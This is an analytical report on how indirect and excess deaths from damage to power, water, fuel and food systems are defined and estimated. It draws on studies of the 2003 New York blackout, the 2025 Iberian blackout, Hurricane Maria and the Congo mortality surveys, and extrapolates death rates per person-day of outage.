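# Indirect mass deaths from attacks on power grids, supply chains and food systems

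## What counts as an indirect death

An attack on a country's electricity, transport, water or farming can kill people who live far from any explosion. A dialysis patient may miss treatment because the clinic has no power, or children may fall ill because their town's pumps have stopped and people are drinking from the river. Epidemiologists call such deaths indirect. Past wars and long blackouts give some evidence of how many indirect deaths a large attack would cause, and researchers use models of nuclear attack to extend that evidence. A newer question is whether failed infrastructure would kill more civilians than weapons would, or far fewer, in a war between AI-run factions, meaning sides whose planning, production and fighting are directed by AI systems. The answer depends on which deaths are counted as indirect and on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

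Critical infrastructure means the systems daily life depends on: electricity, fuel, water, transport, communications, health care and food supply. These systems also depend on one another. Pumps need electricity, many power stations need fuel deliveries, and deliveries need working roads or railways, so a failure in one system can spread to the rest, which engineers call a cascade. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascade that began with an ice storm in southern China in 2008. The storm caused widespread power failures, which interrupted water supply, railways, medical services and supply chains. The storm hit at the peak of Spring Festival travel, and about 5.8 million people were stranded at railway stations. Food ran short and its price rose in 11 provinces. Hospitals are exposed to several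 of these failures at once, since a loss of power, water or communications can force them to cut back or close. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere's dense layers produces a burst of electric and magnetic fields at ground level, called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). A HEMP could start a cascade over a very wide area without any blast on the ground.

### Direct and indirect

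After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the island's government at first counted 64 deaths, while outside researchers estimated thousands. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency then asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how officials should count disaster deaths. The resulting study, *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020), covers natural and man-made disasters and sorts individual deaths into three classes.

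A direct death comes from the forces of the disaster or their direct consequences, such as a collapsing building, flying debris or radiation. An indirect death comes from unsafe or unhealthy conditions around the time of the disaster, including during preparation and recovery. The framework's examples include a patient who dies for lack of dialysis and a family poisoned by carbon monoxide from a badly placed generator. A death is indirect if it would not have happened "but for" those conditions. The third class, partially attributable deaths, covers deaths in which the disaster more likely than not played a part but nobody can prove it, such as when someone with known heart disease dies of a heart attack in an emergency shelter. These deaths can be reclassified as indirect as evidence comes in.

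In an attack, deaths from the force of the weapon are direct, as deaths from wind are in a storm. They include deaths from blast, fire and falling masonry. Deaths from hunger, cold, dirty water and lost medical care are indirect. The CDC's *A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017), the US public health agency's manual for people who fill in death certificates, lists hypothermia among the common causes of direct disaster death. That makes sense in a blizzard, where the cold is the disaster. But an attack on a heating system only removes people's protection from cold that would have come anyway, so the resulting hypothermia deaths are indirect.

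### Purpose and side effect

Neither American definition depends on intention, which is hard to ignore in war. International law and most people's moral judgement treat an army that strikes a power plant to darken a city differently from one that cuts the city's power by accident while firing at nearby troops.

The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets out how the UN human rights office compiles deaths in armed conflict, classifies some deaths by purpose. Intentional killing by starvation counts as a direct death, and so does a death caused by denying someone access to essential goods and services, such as by stopping an ambulance at a checkpoint. If the conflict only causes or worsens a shortage, for instance of medicines, or of food because farms produce less, the resulting deaths count as indirect. Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths*, guidance for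 groups that document war deaths, also counts a sick person's death as indirect if hostilities kept them from reaching a hospital. Two patients in the same town can therefore die of the same untreated illness and be counted differently, one as a direct death because a soldier turned back the ambulance and the other as an indirect death because gunfire blocked the road.

An indirect death is one caused by the conditions an attack creates, whether or not the attacker intended them. Classifying deaths by mechanism rather than by intent is better suited to estimating scale, because starvation kills in the same way whether or not anyone planned it, and the motive for attacking a waterworks is often disputed for years. Intent should still be recorded separately, since an attacker who wants a city to go without water will probably keep preventing repairs.

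### Excess mortality

Counting indirect deaths one by one works badly. Few of them reach a medical examiner or coroner, as the National Academies point out. A doctor in a hospital or nursing home usually signs the certificate, and may have no evidence linking the death to the disaster, or may not think to look for any. Statisticians therefore start from the total. Excess mortality is the number of deaths observed in a period minus the number expected had the event not happened. Checchi and Roberts (2005), in *Interpreting and using mortality data in humanitarian emergencies*, set it out in terms of rates:

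excess deaths = (observed death rate − expected death rate) × population × time

Take an invented country of 10 million people in which 8 of every 1,000 die in an ordinary year. It expects 80,000 deaths. An attack wrecks its infrastructure, and over the following year the death rate is 12 per 1,000, which makes 120,000 deaths. The excess is 40,000. If weapons killed 10,000 people, the other 30,000 deaths are indirect, and the ratio of indirect to direct deaths is 3 to 1. (Strictly, some 80 of the 10,000 would have died that year anyway, at the ordinary rate, but an error of that size does no harm.)

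After the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Fukushima, Morita and colleagues did this subtraction using death records from two cities. They removed deaths that appeared to be caused by physical force, including head injuries, burns and the drownings of 11 March, then compared the remaining deaths with those in other years. According to the National Academies, most of the remaining excess deaths occurred in the first month.

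The expected rate, or baseline, is the weak point of the method. Once the attack has happened, nobody can observe the year that would have followed without it. Suppose the true baseline in the invented country was 7 or 9 instead of 8:

| Baseline, deaths per 1,000 a year | Expected deaths | Excess deaths | Indirect deaths | Indirect deaths per direct death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
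| 8 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 9 | 90,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 2 |

In this case, changing the baseline death rate by an eighth changes the estimated indirect toll by a third. The percentage change in the toll is larger when the observed death rate is closer to the baseline.

The ratio is even less reliable, because it also depends on the count of direct deaths. Tallies built from morgue, media and eyewitness reports tend to miss people killed in remote or dangerous places, according to *Estimating and interpreting mortality data in conflicts* (2025). If weapons killed 15,000 people in the invented country, indirect deaths drop to 25,000 and the ratio to about 1.7 to 1. The ratio also depends on the definition used. Suppose that 10,000 of the original 30,000 indirect deaths were from starvation in a siege intended to starve people. The United Nations rule would count those deaths as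 direct, giving 20,000 direct and 20,000 indirect deaths, a ratio of 1 to 1, although the excess is still 40,000. Some writers, instead of measuring indirect deaths, multiply a count of direct deaths by a ratio from earlier wars. But those ratios range from 1 to 15 indirect deaths per direct death, and the same article finds no solid evidence that a ratio from one war applies to another.

The number of excess deaths depends as much on the size of the population and the length of the crisis as on the peak death rate. Relief workers usually give death rates per 10,000 people per day, and many agencies have treated a rate of 1, about 36 per 1,000 a year, as the threshold for an emergency. The invented country has 40,000 excess deaths even though its rate reaches only 0.33, well below that threshold. Checchi and Roberts give two real cases. When 400,000 Kurds fled northern Iraq in the spring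 of 1991, their death rate peaked at 10.4, and there were about 6,200 excess deaths. Among 1.3 million displaced people in northern Uganda in 2005, the rate averaged only 1.54 over about seven months, against a baseline of 0.44, but there were about 28,000 excess deaths.

### Where the baseline comes from

The best-known dispute over a baseline concerns Congo. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, the last of five surveys by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, put the excess at 5.4 million deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. The committee assumed that without the war 1.5 of every 1,000 people would have died each month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report, a research project on trends in war, argued that the right figure was 2.0, the rate in western Congo in 2000. That change cut the excess deaths in the last three surveys from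 over 2.8 million to under 900,000, according to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010). The two totals imply an observed rate of roughly 2.2, which is only slightly above the 2.0 baseline.

Congo Research Group's *how many people really died in congo* (2010) leans towards the lower baseline. The 1984 census gave 1.3 and UNICEF gave 1.2 for 1996, so the committee had already chosen a high figure to avoid exaggerating the toll. Another reason to doubt 2.0 is that it comes from the west in 2000, two years into the war. If the war had raised deaths there too, by wrecking the economy, that baseline hides part of the toll. But the lower baseline is an African average, which may be too low for a state that was already failing before the war. The higher baseline looks harder to defend, though neither side can settle the matter from data, and the dispute is over about two million deaths.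 The critics also objected to the first two surveys because their samples were not representative, a problem that changing the baseline does not fix.

Baselines also go out of date. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, notes that the emergency threshold of 1 death per 10,000 people per day dates from 1985 and is now four times the average death rate in sub-Saharan Africa. An analyst who uses a baseline from before a population became healthier will report too few excess deaths.

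Good records reduce disagreement about death tolls but don't end it. Puerto Rico registers its deaths, yet the Hurricane Maria studies that the National Academies reviewed give estimates from 1,139 to 4,645 excess deaths for the last months of 2017. The lowest is from Santos-Lozada and Howard, who deliberately compared each month with the top of its historical range instead of the average. The highest is from a Harvard survey of 3,299 households, with a margin of error from 793 to 8,498. A George Washington University team estimated 2,098 excess deaths up to December and 2,975 up to the end of February, and the second figure became the official toll.

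Part of that argument was about people who had left. If half a million people flee the invented country at the start of the year, expected deaths fall from 80,000 to 76,000, so the same 120,000 deaths are an excess of 44,000 instead of 40,000. The George Washington team used air-travel data to reduce its estimate of Puerto Rico's population in this way. Howard and Santos-Lozada replied that the correction was too large, and the team answered that ignoring so large an exodus would seriously bias the results. The uncertainty would be much greater after a long collapse, with millions of people moving and no airline records.

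### Hard cases

A man wounded by a shell fragment dies on the second day because the hospital has no power for the surgery that could have saved him. Both the wound and the outage were necessary for his death. The National Academies' wording suggests that his death is direct. Its example is a head injury that leads to coma and then to fatal pneumonia, and a death from the original injury stays direct even if it comes years later. This rule counts him only once, but it also counts every wounded person who dies for lack of a working operating theatre as a direct death. Subtracting direct deaths from the total therefore gives a figure for indirect deaths that is lower than the number of lives that working infrastructure would have saved.

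Suppose a frail patient dies in the first week of a blackout but would have died a month later with the power on. The CDC manual instructs the certifier to imagine that the disaster had not happened and ask, "would the person have died when he/she did?" The answer is no, so the death is indirect. Whether it also counts as an excess death depends on the period measured. It adds one to the excess over the first two weeks but nothing over the whole year, because the patient would have died that year anyway. The 40,000 excess deaths in the invented country are in effect people who would otherwise have been alive at the end of the year, so the figure mostly leaves out people whose deaths the attack hastened by a few weeks. A perfect set of death certificates would therefore show more than 30,000 indirect deaths, but real certificates nearly always show fewer because so many of them never mention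 the disaster.

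## How people die in a blackout of hours or days

Losing electricity or gas at home can kill people in at least nineteen ways. Some, such as carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator, are well known, while others get little attention. A blackout usually kills few people unless it coincides with another hazard, such as a heat wave. Short blackouts are still a good starting point for estimating the toll of a long one, because some happen in ordinary weather with no war or disaster under way. Researchers can compare deaths during these outages with the number expected, and the difference mainly reflects the loss of power.

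Governments often justify protecting critical infrastructure on the grounds that its loss would kill people. Yates (2014), in *A framework for studying mortality arising from critical infrastructure loss*, found that researchers had hardly studied that link, though they had written a great deal about the economic cost of such failures. Yates proposed tracing each death through four stages: an initiating circumstance, the loss of infrastructure, a hazard and the cause of death. For example, a storm brings down power lines, a house loses power, fumes from a generator fill the rooms and someone dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. A death counts only if the stages happened in that order and the person would not have died when they did without the failure. It must also fall between two days before the failure and one year after its acute phase. The period starts before the failure because some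 people die preparing for an outage they expect. Yates put most deaths within 14 days of the failure, which suits short outages but may not hold for one that lasts for months.

### From the outage to the death

During blackouts, carbon monoxide kills people who run a generator in a garage or bring a charcoal grill indoors to cook and keep warm, because the gas builds up unnoticed. *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health* (Klinger, Landeg and Murray, 2014) reported that generators caused 83% of fatal carbon monoxide cases in disasters. After Superstorm Sandy hit New York in October 2012, emergency visits and poison-centre calls about the gas stayed above normal for ten days, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* (Lane, Charles-Guzman and colleagues, 2013). Improvised heating and lighting also start fires, often from unattended candles.

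Blackouts also kill people by stopping the medical equipment they use at home, such as ventilators, oxygen concentrators and nebulisers, which turn asthma medicine into a mist. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the share is nearly 17%, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Dialysis patients depend on their clinic having power. If they miss a session, potassium can build up in their blood to a life-threatening level. At one point during Sandy, 27 patients were waiting for dialysis in a single emergency department, according to Klinger and colleagues. Hospitals receive these extra patients while their staff are having trouble getting to work.

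The effect of heat during a blackout depends on the city as well as the weather. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated a five-day heat wave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, with the power off everywhere for 48 hours and returning gradually over the next 72. They estimated the temperature each resident would experience hour by hour, indoors and out. In Phoenix, where 99% of homes have central air conditioning, the average temperature residents experienced rose from 26.3°C with the power on to 32.7°C with it off, while in Detroit it rose only from 25.3°C to 26.9°C. In the simulation, the blackout more than doubled heat deaths in all three cities, and over half of Phoenix's residents needed medical attention. The simulation assumes everyone stays at home, so it does not account for people who would go somewhere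 cooler.

When the power failed in parts of New York in cold weather between 2002 and 2014, deaths there rose by about 6% (95% confidence interval 1 to 12%). Most local outages in warm weather produced no clear rise.

Darkness and failed traffic lights cause falls and collisions. In March 2011, during the planned blackouts after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, a 69-year-old motorcyclist died after hitting a car at a crossing in Annaka where the lights were off. During the New York blackout of August 2003, a 17-year-old fell from a roof while trying to rob a shoe store in Brooklyn. Spoiled food is a more common problem, and diarrhoeal illness increased in New York after the 2003 blackout as people ate meat and seafood that had gone bad.

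Most of these deaths leave evidence a coroner can find, but a heart attack brought on by a blackout looks like any other heart attack. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a study of over 23 million Americans aged 65 and over, gives some evidence that outages affect the heart. In the week after an outage of at least eight hours, emergency admissions for cardiovascular disease rose by 4% (interval 2 to 6%), with the strongest link on the day after the outage. Respiratory admissions rose by 5%. The study counted outages that reached as few as 1% of a county's customers, so many of the patients in the comparison never lost power, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

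### New York, August 2003

The power failed in New York at about 4:10 pm on 14 August 2003, in a blackout that affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening. The city's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide.

Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, estimated that the 2003 New York City blackout led to about 90 additional deaths. They fitted a statistical model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends, and compared deaths on the blackout days with its predictions. Deaths rose by 28% overall. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28 to 287%) and deaths from all other causes by 25% (12 to 41%). Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power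 outage* divides the 90 deaths into 12 from accidents, 38 from cardiovascular conditions, 3 from respiratory problems and 37 from other illnesses. Since the 78 non-accidental deaths were a 25% rise, about 310 people would have died of such causes over the two days anyway, and the interval corresponds to about 36 to 125 additional non-accidental deaths.

The rise has many possible causes. About 350,000 people were on subway trains when the power went off, and rescuers freed people from lifts about 800 times. Water pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors. Ambulances were slower, and most pharmacies closed, which could have endangered people who were short of medicine. Nobody knows how many deaths each of these caused, because death records don't show whether a man with heart disease had just climbed twenty flights of stairs. Temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit, not high enough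 to count as a heat wave. Heat alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because the model adjusted for outdoor temperature, and respiratory admissions rose more than on other equally hot days. The loss of air conditioning may still have caused some of the deaths, because it made homes hotter than they would normally be at that outdoor temperature.

If a blackout only hastens the deaths of people who were about to die, deaths should fall below normal after the peak. Anderson and Bell instead found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. A bigger weakness is that the estimate rests on two days in one city, and the model would count anything else unusual about those days as an effect of the blackout.

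### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. The weather was mild. Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of them were from carbon monoxide or fire.

Spain's daily mortality monitoring system compares deaths reported by civil registries with the number expected by a model. The blackout cut off these reports for a few days. Once they had caught up, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the blackout, then 84 and 83 more on the next two days. Over the three days there were 147 excess deaths (interval −35 to 330), 4.2% above the expected number.

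The interval, which includes zero, is probably too wide. Its width is the sum of the three daily margins, which assumes that the model's errors on all three days ran in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would be about 40 to 250. However, a simpler check suggests that the excess could be due to chance. García-García and colleagues compared it with the excesses on 162 days in the same weeks of spring over six years, and it was the twelfth highest. Excesses of that size occur on about one day in fourteen, usually without a blackout.

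Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, repeated the exercise for both countries. They built three models from daily deaths in 22 regions since 2010, tested each by having it predict successive weeks of early 2025, and used the most accurate one to estimate what would have happened without the blackout. Over three days they found 167 excess deaths in Spain, with an interval from 28 to 300. For Portugal they found 6, with an interval from −65 to 73. (They give the Spanish rise as 2.4%, but 167 is nearly 5% of the 3,483 deaths that the monitoring system expected for those days.)

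The two Spanish totals agree well, as expected, because both studies count the same deaths. The ages of those who died are less certain. García-García and colleagues found the clearest excess among people aged 65 to 84, with 94 extra deaths and an interval from 63 to 125. That interval is much too narrow, because chance alone would move the three-day count of all deaths in this age group by about 70 either way. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the largest excess among people aged 85 and over, nearly all of it among women. That pattern would fit a failure of home nursing or care homes, although with so many combinations of age, sex and country, some will show a large excess by chance.

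The official count of seven deaths in Spain is almost certainly too low, as the count of six was in New York. But it isn't clear that the blackout shortened the other 160 lives by much. Over the full week, the Spanish excess fell from 167 to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. Very frail people may have died a few days early, leaving fewer deaths for the rest of the week. The extra days also add random variation, which could hide a real excess of 167.

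### Storms that also cut the power

Most large outages come with a storm, which makes the effect of losing power harder to isolate. A typhoon struck the area around Tokyo in hot weather on 9 September 2019. Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues (2024), in *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, compared 46 fire-service districts that lost power with 90 that did not. They left out Tokyo itself because they lacked its ambulance data. Ambulance trips for heat illness doubled in the districts without power. Deaths from all causes rose by 11% (interval 2 to 22%) over the first three days, then returned to normal.

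The "little evidence" of a link with mortality reported in the study's summary refers only to a separate calculation of whether hot weather became more deadly as a district lost more of its electricity. Yamasaki and colleagues found no sign that it did, but the interval still allows for heat to have been about a fifth more deadly where supply fell by 20%. The 11% rise is hard to attribute to the outage alone, because the districts that lost power also tended to be those the typhoon hit hardest. In Chiba, the prefecture with the worst outages, officials registered only nine disaster-related deaths, most of them linked to the lack of electricity.

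*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that did not. All the homes went through the same hurricane, which helps separate the effect of the outage from that of the storm. Residents of homes that lost power had roughly 25% higher odds of dying within seven days and about 10% higher odds of dying within 30 days. If the outage had killed only residents with less than a month to live, the difference would have disappeared by day 30.

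### Why the results differ

Deaths rose by 28% in New York but by only 4 or 5% in Spain. The New York outage lasted up to three times as long, in hotter weather, and hit a city of tall buildings while hundreds of thousands of people were underground. The Iberian blackout also affected Portugal, where there was no clear rise in deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that Portugal may have had better backup power and better-organised care for old people, or that power returned sooner there. The difference may also be due to chance, because the estimate for Portugal has a wide uncertainty interval.

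Some of the gap between New York and Spain probably reflects which blackouts get studied and published. Anderson and Bell chose a famous blackout in one city, and researchers are less likely to write up an outage with no apparent effect. Most of New York's local warm-weather outages had no clear effect on deaths, which suggests that 28% is not typical.

### Deaths per person-day

A percentage rise says little about how many people would die in a bigger or longer blackout. For that it helps to count person-days of outage, where one person-day is one person without power for one day. The Iberian blackout affected regions with a combined population of about 55 million for about ten hours, which makes 22.9 million person-days. Konstantinoudis and Riou's central estimates for the two countries add up to 173 deaths over three days:

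173 deaths ÷ 22.9 million person-days = about 7.5 deaths per million person-days

If 330 million Americans lost power for a year and died at the same rate, the outage would total about 120 billion person-days and cause about 910,000 additional deaths, or 0.28% of the population.

*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* gives the city's population as over eight million. If all of them had been without power for 29 hours, from the afternoon of the 14th to the following evening, the outage would have totaled 9.7 million person-days. Many got their power back sooner, so the true death rate per person-day is higher than this figure implies. The last row of the table therefore assumes an average outage of 20 hours, and it also uses the upper ends of Anderson and Bell's intervals for the number of deaths.

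| Basis | Deaths | Person-days (millions) | Deaths per million person-days | 330 million people for a year | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, deaths over 3 days | 173 | 22.9 | 7.5 | 910,000 | 0.28% |
| Iberia, deaths over 7 days | 53 | 22.9 | 2.3 | 280,000 | 0.08% |
| New York, 29 hours | 90 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 1.1 million | 0.34% |
| New York, 20 hours, highest deaths | 153 | 6.7 | 23 | 2.8 million | 0.84% |

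New York and Iberia are much closer by this measure than in percentage terms, because the New York outage lasted longer. All of the inputs are uncertain. If the errors for Spain and Portugal are independent, the three-day total could be from about 20 to 325 deaths, and the American figure from 110,000 to 1.7 million. The ten-hour average is also approximate, because nobody has published restoration times by district. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again by about five in the afternoon, while other places had none until the next morning. If the average was seven hours, the rate would rise to about 11 and the American total to 1.3 million.

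The larger assumption is that the death rate stays the same for a year. There are two reasons to expect it to fall. Some deaths happen mostly on the first day, such as those of people stuck in lifts and subway tunnels when the power fails. And after some weeks, few people would be left who are so frail that a few hours without power would kill them. But a year without power includes a summer and a winter, and the simulations for Phoenix suggest that a few hot days could raise the rate a lot. Hospitals also get through a short outage on stored fuel and medicine, which would run out in an outage lasting months.

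A rate of 7.5 per million person-days adds less than 0.1 deaths per 10,000 people per day, while relief agencies have treated a rate of 1 as an emergency. Even so, 910,000 deaths would be a national catastrophe. For nine in ten Americans to die within a year of losing the grid, as has been claimed, the rate would have to be more than 300 times Iberia's and more than 100 times the highest estimate for New York in 2003. Generator fumes, failed ventilators and additional heart attacks kill far too few people to reach that rate. Most of the deaths would have to come from hunger, dirty water and untreated disease, and a blackout of ten or even thirty hours ends before any of these can kill large numbers of people.

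## When an outage outlasts the reserves of water, fuel and medicine

A blackout of a day or two usually ends before stored water and generator diesel run out. In a longer blackout these stocks do run out, and each shortage puts a new group of people at risk. Deaths therefore do not necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the outage. Daily deaths can fall for weeks as people adapt and crews reconnect homes, or jump when a supply that cannot be replenished is exhausted.

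Dialysis shows how much the death rate could jump once reserves run out. About half a million Americans depend on it, and most would die within weeks without it. If people died at the same rate as in the Iberian blackout, 7.5 deaths per million person-days, a month without power across the United States would kill about 74,000 people. Losing dialysis for that month could kill several times as many.

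### What runs out, and when

Batteries usually run out first. Those in phone masts, home ventilators and portable oxygen machines last for hours, seldom more than a day. Oxygen patients can switch to cylinders, which need deliveries but no power. A car can charge small devices. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) found in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* that homes on the island lacked mobile coverage for an average of 41 days between the hurricane and the end of 2017. In the most remote areas, 8.8% of households reported being unable to reach the emergency services by phone.

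Hospitals and waterworks have generators, commonly with fuel for a few days. US accreditors ask hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside supplies, though the plan may be to evacuate. After that, the generators need regular fuel deliveries, and emergency generators tend to break down if they run for months. *Integrating Community Vulnerabilities into the Assessment of Disaster-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Fine, 2020) reports that only three of Puerto Rico's major hospitals were working three days after Hurricane Maria. A month after the storm, 40% of the hospitals that officials were tracking still ran on generators. The generators also polluted the air, and sulphur dioxide exceeded federal limits on 80% of the days it was measured.

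A town's water tanks often hold about a day's supply. Once they drain, pressure in the pipes falls and dirty water can seep in, so tap water may be unsafe even after service returns. Sewage can overflow within hours where it has to be pumped uphill. Bottled water, tankers and chlorine can provide drinking water, but hardly enough for washing and flushing, and boiling water uses scarce fuel. In Puerto Rico, households lacked water for 68 days on average. Some communities turned to natural freshwater sources, and illness from unclean water increased, according to Fine.

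Hospitals keep days or weeks of most drugs and fluids. Red blood cells last about six weeks in a refrigerator, but platelets last only about a week. Staff can make these stocks last longer by postponing operations and moving patients elsewhere. A disaster can also cause shortages far away. Factories in Puerto Rico made many of the small saline bags that American hospitals use, and the mainland ran short of them after Hurricane Maria.

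Most insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, and many patients have at least a month's supply at home. But people with type 1 diabetes have no substitute for insulin and would probably die within days or weeks of their last dose. Dialysis patients have less time. They usually need three sessions a week, each using over 100 litres of purified water, and those with no kidney function left seldom live more than a week or two after stopping. A strict diet and drugs that bind potassium can extend their survival by a few days. Puerto Rico's dialysis centres ran on generators, and some patients moved to clinics off the island. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* traced these moves through treatment records.

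About two million Americans have type 1 diabetes. If all of them and every dialysis patient died, the toll would be 2.5 million, nearly three times what the Iberian rate gives for a year without power but still less than 1% of the population. Patients with heart failure, epilepsy or transplanted organs would die too, though mostly more slowly.

Repair crews also need fuel. Utilities' depots are unlikely to hold enough for months of work, and most filling stations can't pump petrol without electricity. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, argue that generators, stored fuel and priority for refuelling aren't enough without regional agreement on what to restore first. If tankers can't bring fuel from a region that still has power, shortages will slow repairs during a long outage. Spare parts can take even longer to arrive. A large American-made transformer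 takes 12 to 24 months to be delivered, according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019).

### Counting the dead after Maria

The two best-known estimates of Maria's toll, 4,645 and 2,975, come from different methods and cover different periods. Kishore and colleagues surveyed households in early 2018. They chose 104 neighbourhoods, from the least to the most remote, picked about 35 homes at random in each, and asked one adult who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. The homes had 9,522 members, of whom 18 died before the storm and 38 between the storm and the end of December. The death rate after the storm was therefore:

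38 deaths ÷ (9,504 people × 102/365 of a year) = 14.3 per 1,000 a year

The official rate for the same months of 2016 was about 8.8, which would have meant 23 deaths in these homes. The estimate of 4,645 is therefore based on about 15 additional deaths, each representing some 320 on the island. Chance could easily move the count of 38 deaths by 12 either way, which is why the interval runs from 793 to 8,498. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, because nobody was left to interview. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval from 1,506 to 9,889.

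*Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a George Washington University study commissioned by the island's governor, used all registered deaths instead of a sample. From September to December, 11,375 deaths were registered. A model fitted to the previous seven years predicted 9,277, leaving an excess of 2,098 (interval 1,872 to 2,315). The official toll of 2,975 also covers January and February, so 2,098 is the figure to compare with the survey's estimate.

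The registry figure of 2,098 lies well inside the survey's interval, and chance could explain the gap between it and the survey's central estimate of 4,645. If 2,098 were right, a survey of this size would find about 30 deaths on average, and 38 or more about one time in eleven. But the central estimate is almost certainly too high. If it were right, the registry would have missed about 2,500 deaths in four months. The average time to register a death rose from 12 days to 17 after the storm, but that delay can't account for so many missing deaths. The survey team could not check its estimate against the registry at the time because the government had stopped sharing its death records (Harvard FXB Center, *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ*, 2018).

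The official figure has its own problem, the correction for people who left. In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) put the six-month excess at 1,191 if the population had followed its earlier trend and 2,975 after allowing for the exodus, so the correction accounts for 60% of the toll. It lowers expected deaths by nearly 12%, from 15,417 to 13,633, although the university estimated that the population fell by only 8% between mid-September and mid-February. In the household survey, the median age was 25 for those who left and 50 for those who stayed or died. Younger people are less likely to die, so the departures should have reduced expected deaths by less than 8%.

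The excess would be about 2,400 if expected deaths had fallen by 8% throughout, and about 1,800 if they had fallen by 4%. A six-month toll between 1,200 and 2,400 therefore looks more likely than 2,975. Such a toll would exclude anyone who fled and died elsewhere. Marazzi and colleagues looked for these deaths among Puerto Ricans on the mainland, and *Study shows higher death toll* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that they raise the total.

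### How much was due to the lost electricity

Households went 84 days without electricity on average before the end of 2017. For 3.3 million people that makes about 280 million person-days of outage:

2,098 deaths ÷ 280 million person-days = about 7.5 deaths per million person-days

This is the same rate as in Iberia, where the power was off for ten hours. The exact match is a coincidence, since the survey's 4,645 deaths would give a rate of about 17 and Santos-Lozada and Howard's estimate of 1,139 would give 4. Still, an outage some 200 times as long did not produce a rate many times higher. The calculation also includes every excess death, even those from wind and floods, so the true rate of deaths from lost power was lower.

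The daily toll also did not rise as the weeks passed. The George Washington figures work out at about 30 excess deaths a day from the storm to the end of October, 14 a day in November and December, and 15 a day in January and February. Fine reports that nearly 94% of the island lacked power after three weeks and about half after three months. Deaths fell as power returned, as they would if the outage was killing people, but roads, clinics and water supplies were recovering at the same time. The estimate may have stopped falling after December partly because of the correction for people leaving the island, which has a larger effect as departures add up.

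Relatives blamed delayed or prevented medical care for about a third of the 38 deaths in the survey, and the hurricane itself for nearly a tenth. Kishore and colleagues could not verify these accounts. Among all households, 14.4% had trouble getting medicines, 9.5% had trouble using breathing equipment that needed electricity and 8.6% found a medical facility closed. Only the trouble with breathing equipment can be clearly linked to the power failure, because a blocked road or a flooded building can also keep a patient from a pharmacy or clinic.

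Death rates were no higher in the remote areas that waited longest for power. This is only weak evidence that the length of an outage matters little, because 38 deaths spread over eight levels of remoteness could have revealed only a very large difference. Recorded causes of death don't settle the question either. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* found a higher risk of death from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis, chronic respiratory disease and Alzheimer's in the six months after the storm. Lost power can worsen all of these, but so can stress, damaged housing and a shortage of doctors. According to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying*, the team behind the official estimate said further research was needed to establish how the hurricane was involved in each death.

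The 64 deaths on the official list were mostly direct, so well over 90% of the excess deaths were probably indirect. The loss of electricity probably contributed to many of these, but no one yet knows whether it was decisive in a quarter of them or in three quarters.

Some deaths may also come long after the power returns. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* studied 501 storms and estimated that the average storm leads to 7,000 to 11,000 excess deaths over 15 years. Most of those storms cut the power for days at most, so if the estimate is right, most of the deaths must have a cause other than lost electricity, such as lasting poverty.

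### What outside help prevented

A month after Hurricane Maria, emergency workers were still providing nearly a million meals a day, enough to give three in ten islanders one meal each. Puerto Rico imports most of its food, and ships kept arriving. Starvation does not appear among the causes of death that rose. Diesel, medicines and repair crews also came from the mainland, and some patients who could not have waited for repairs left the island.

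Nobody has measured how many lives this help saved, because there was no similar island without help to compare. Dialysis patients give an idea of the scale. Roughly 6,000 Puerto Ricans were on dialysis, and most would have died if the centres had gone without fuel for a month and no patients had been able to leave. Those deaths alone would have exceeded the official toll. The rate of 7.5 deaths per million person-days comes from a long outage in which a rich, undamaged country provided help, so it is a poor guide to long outages without such help.

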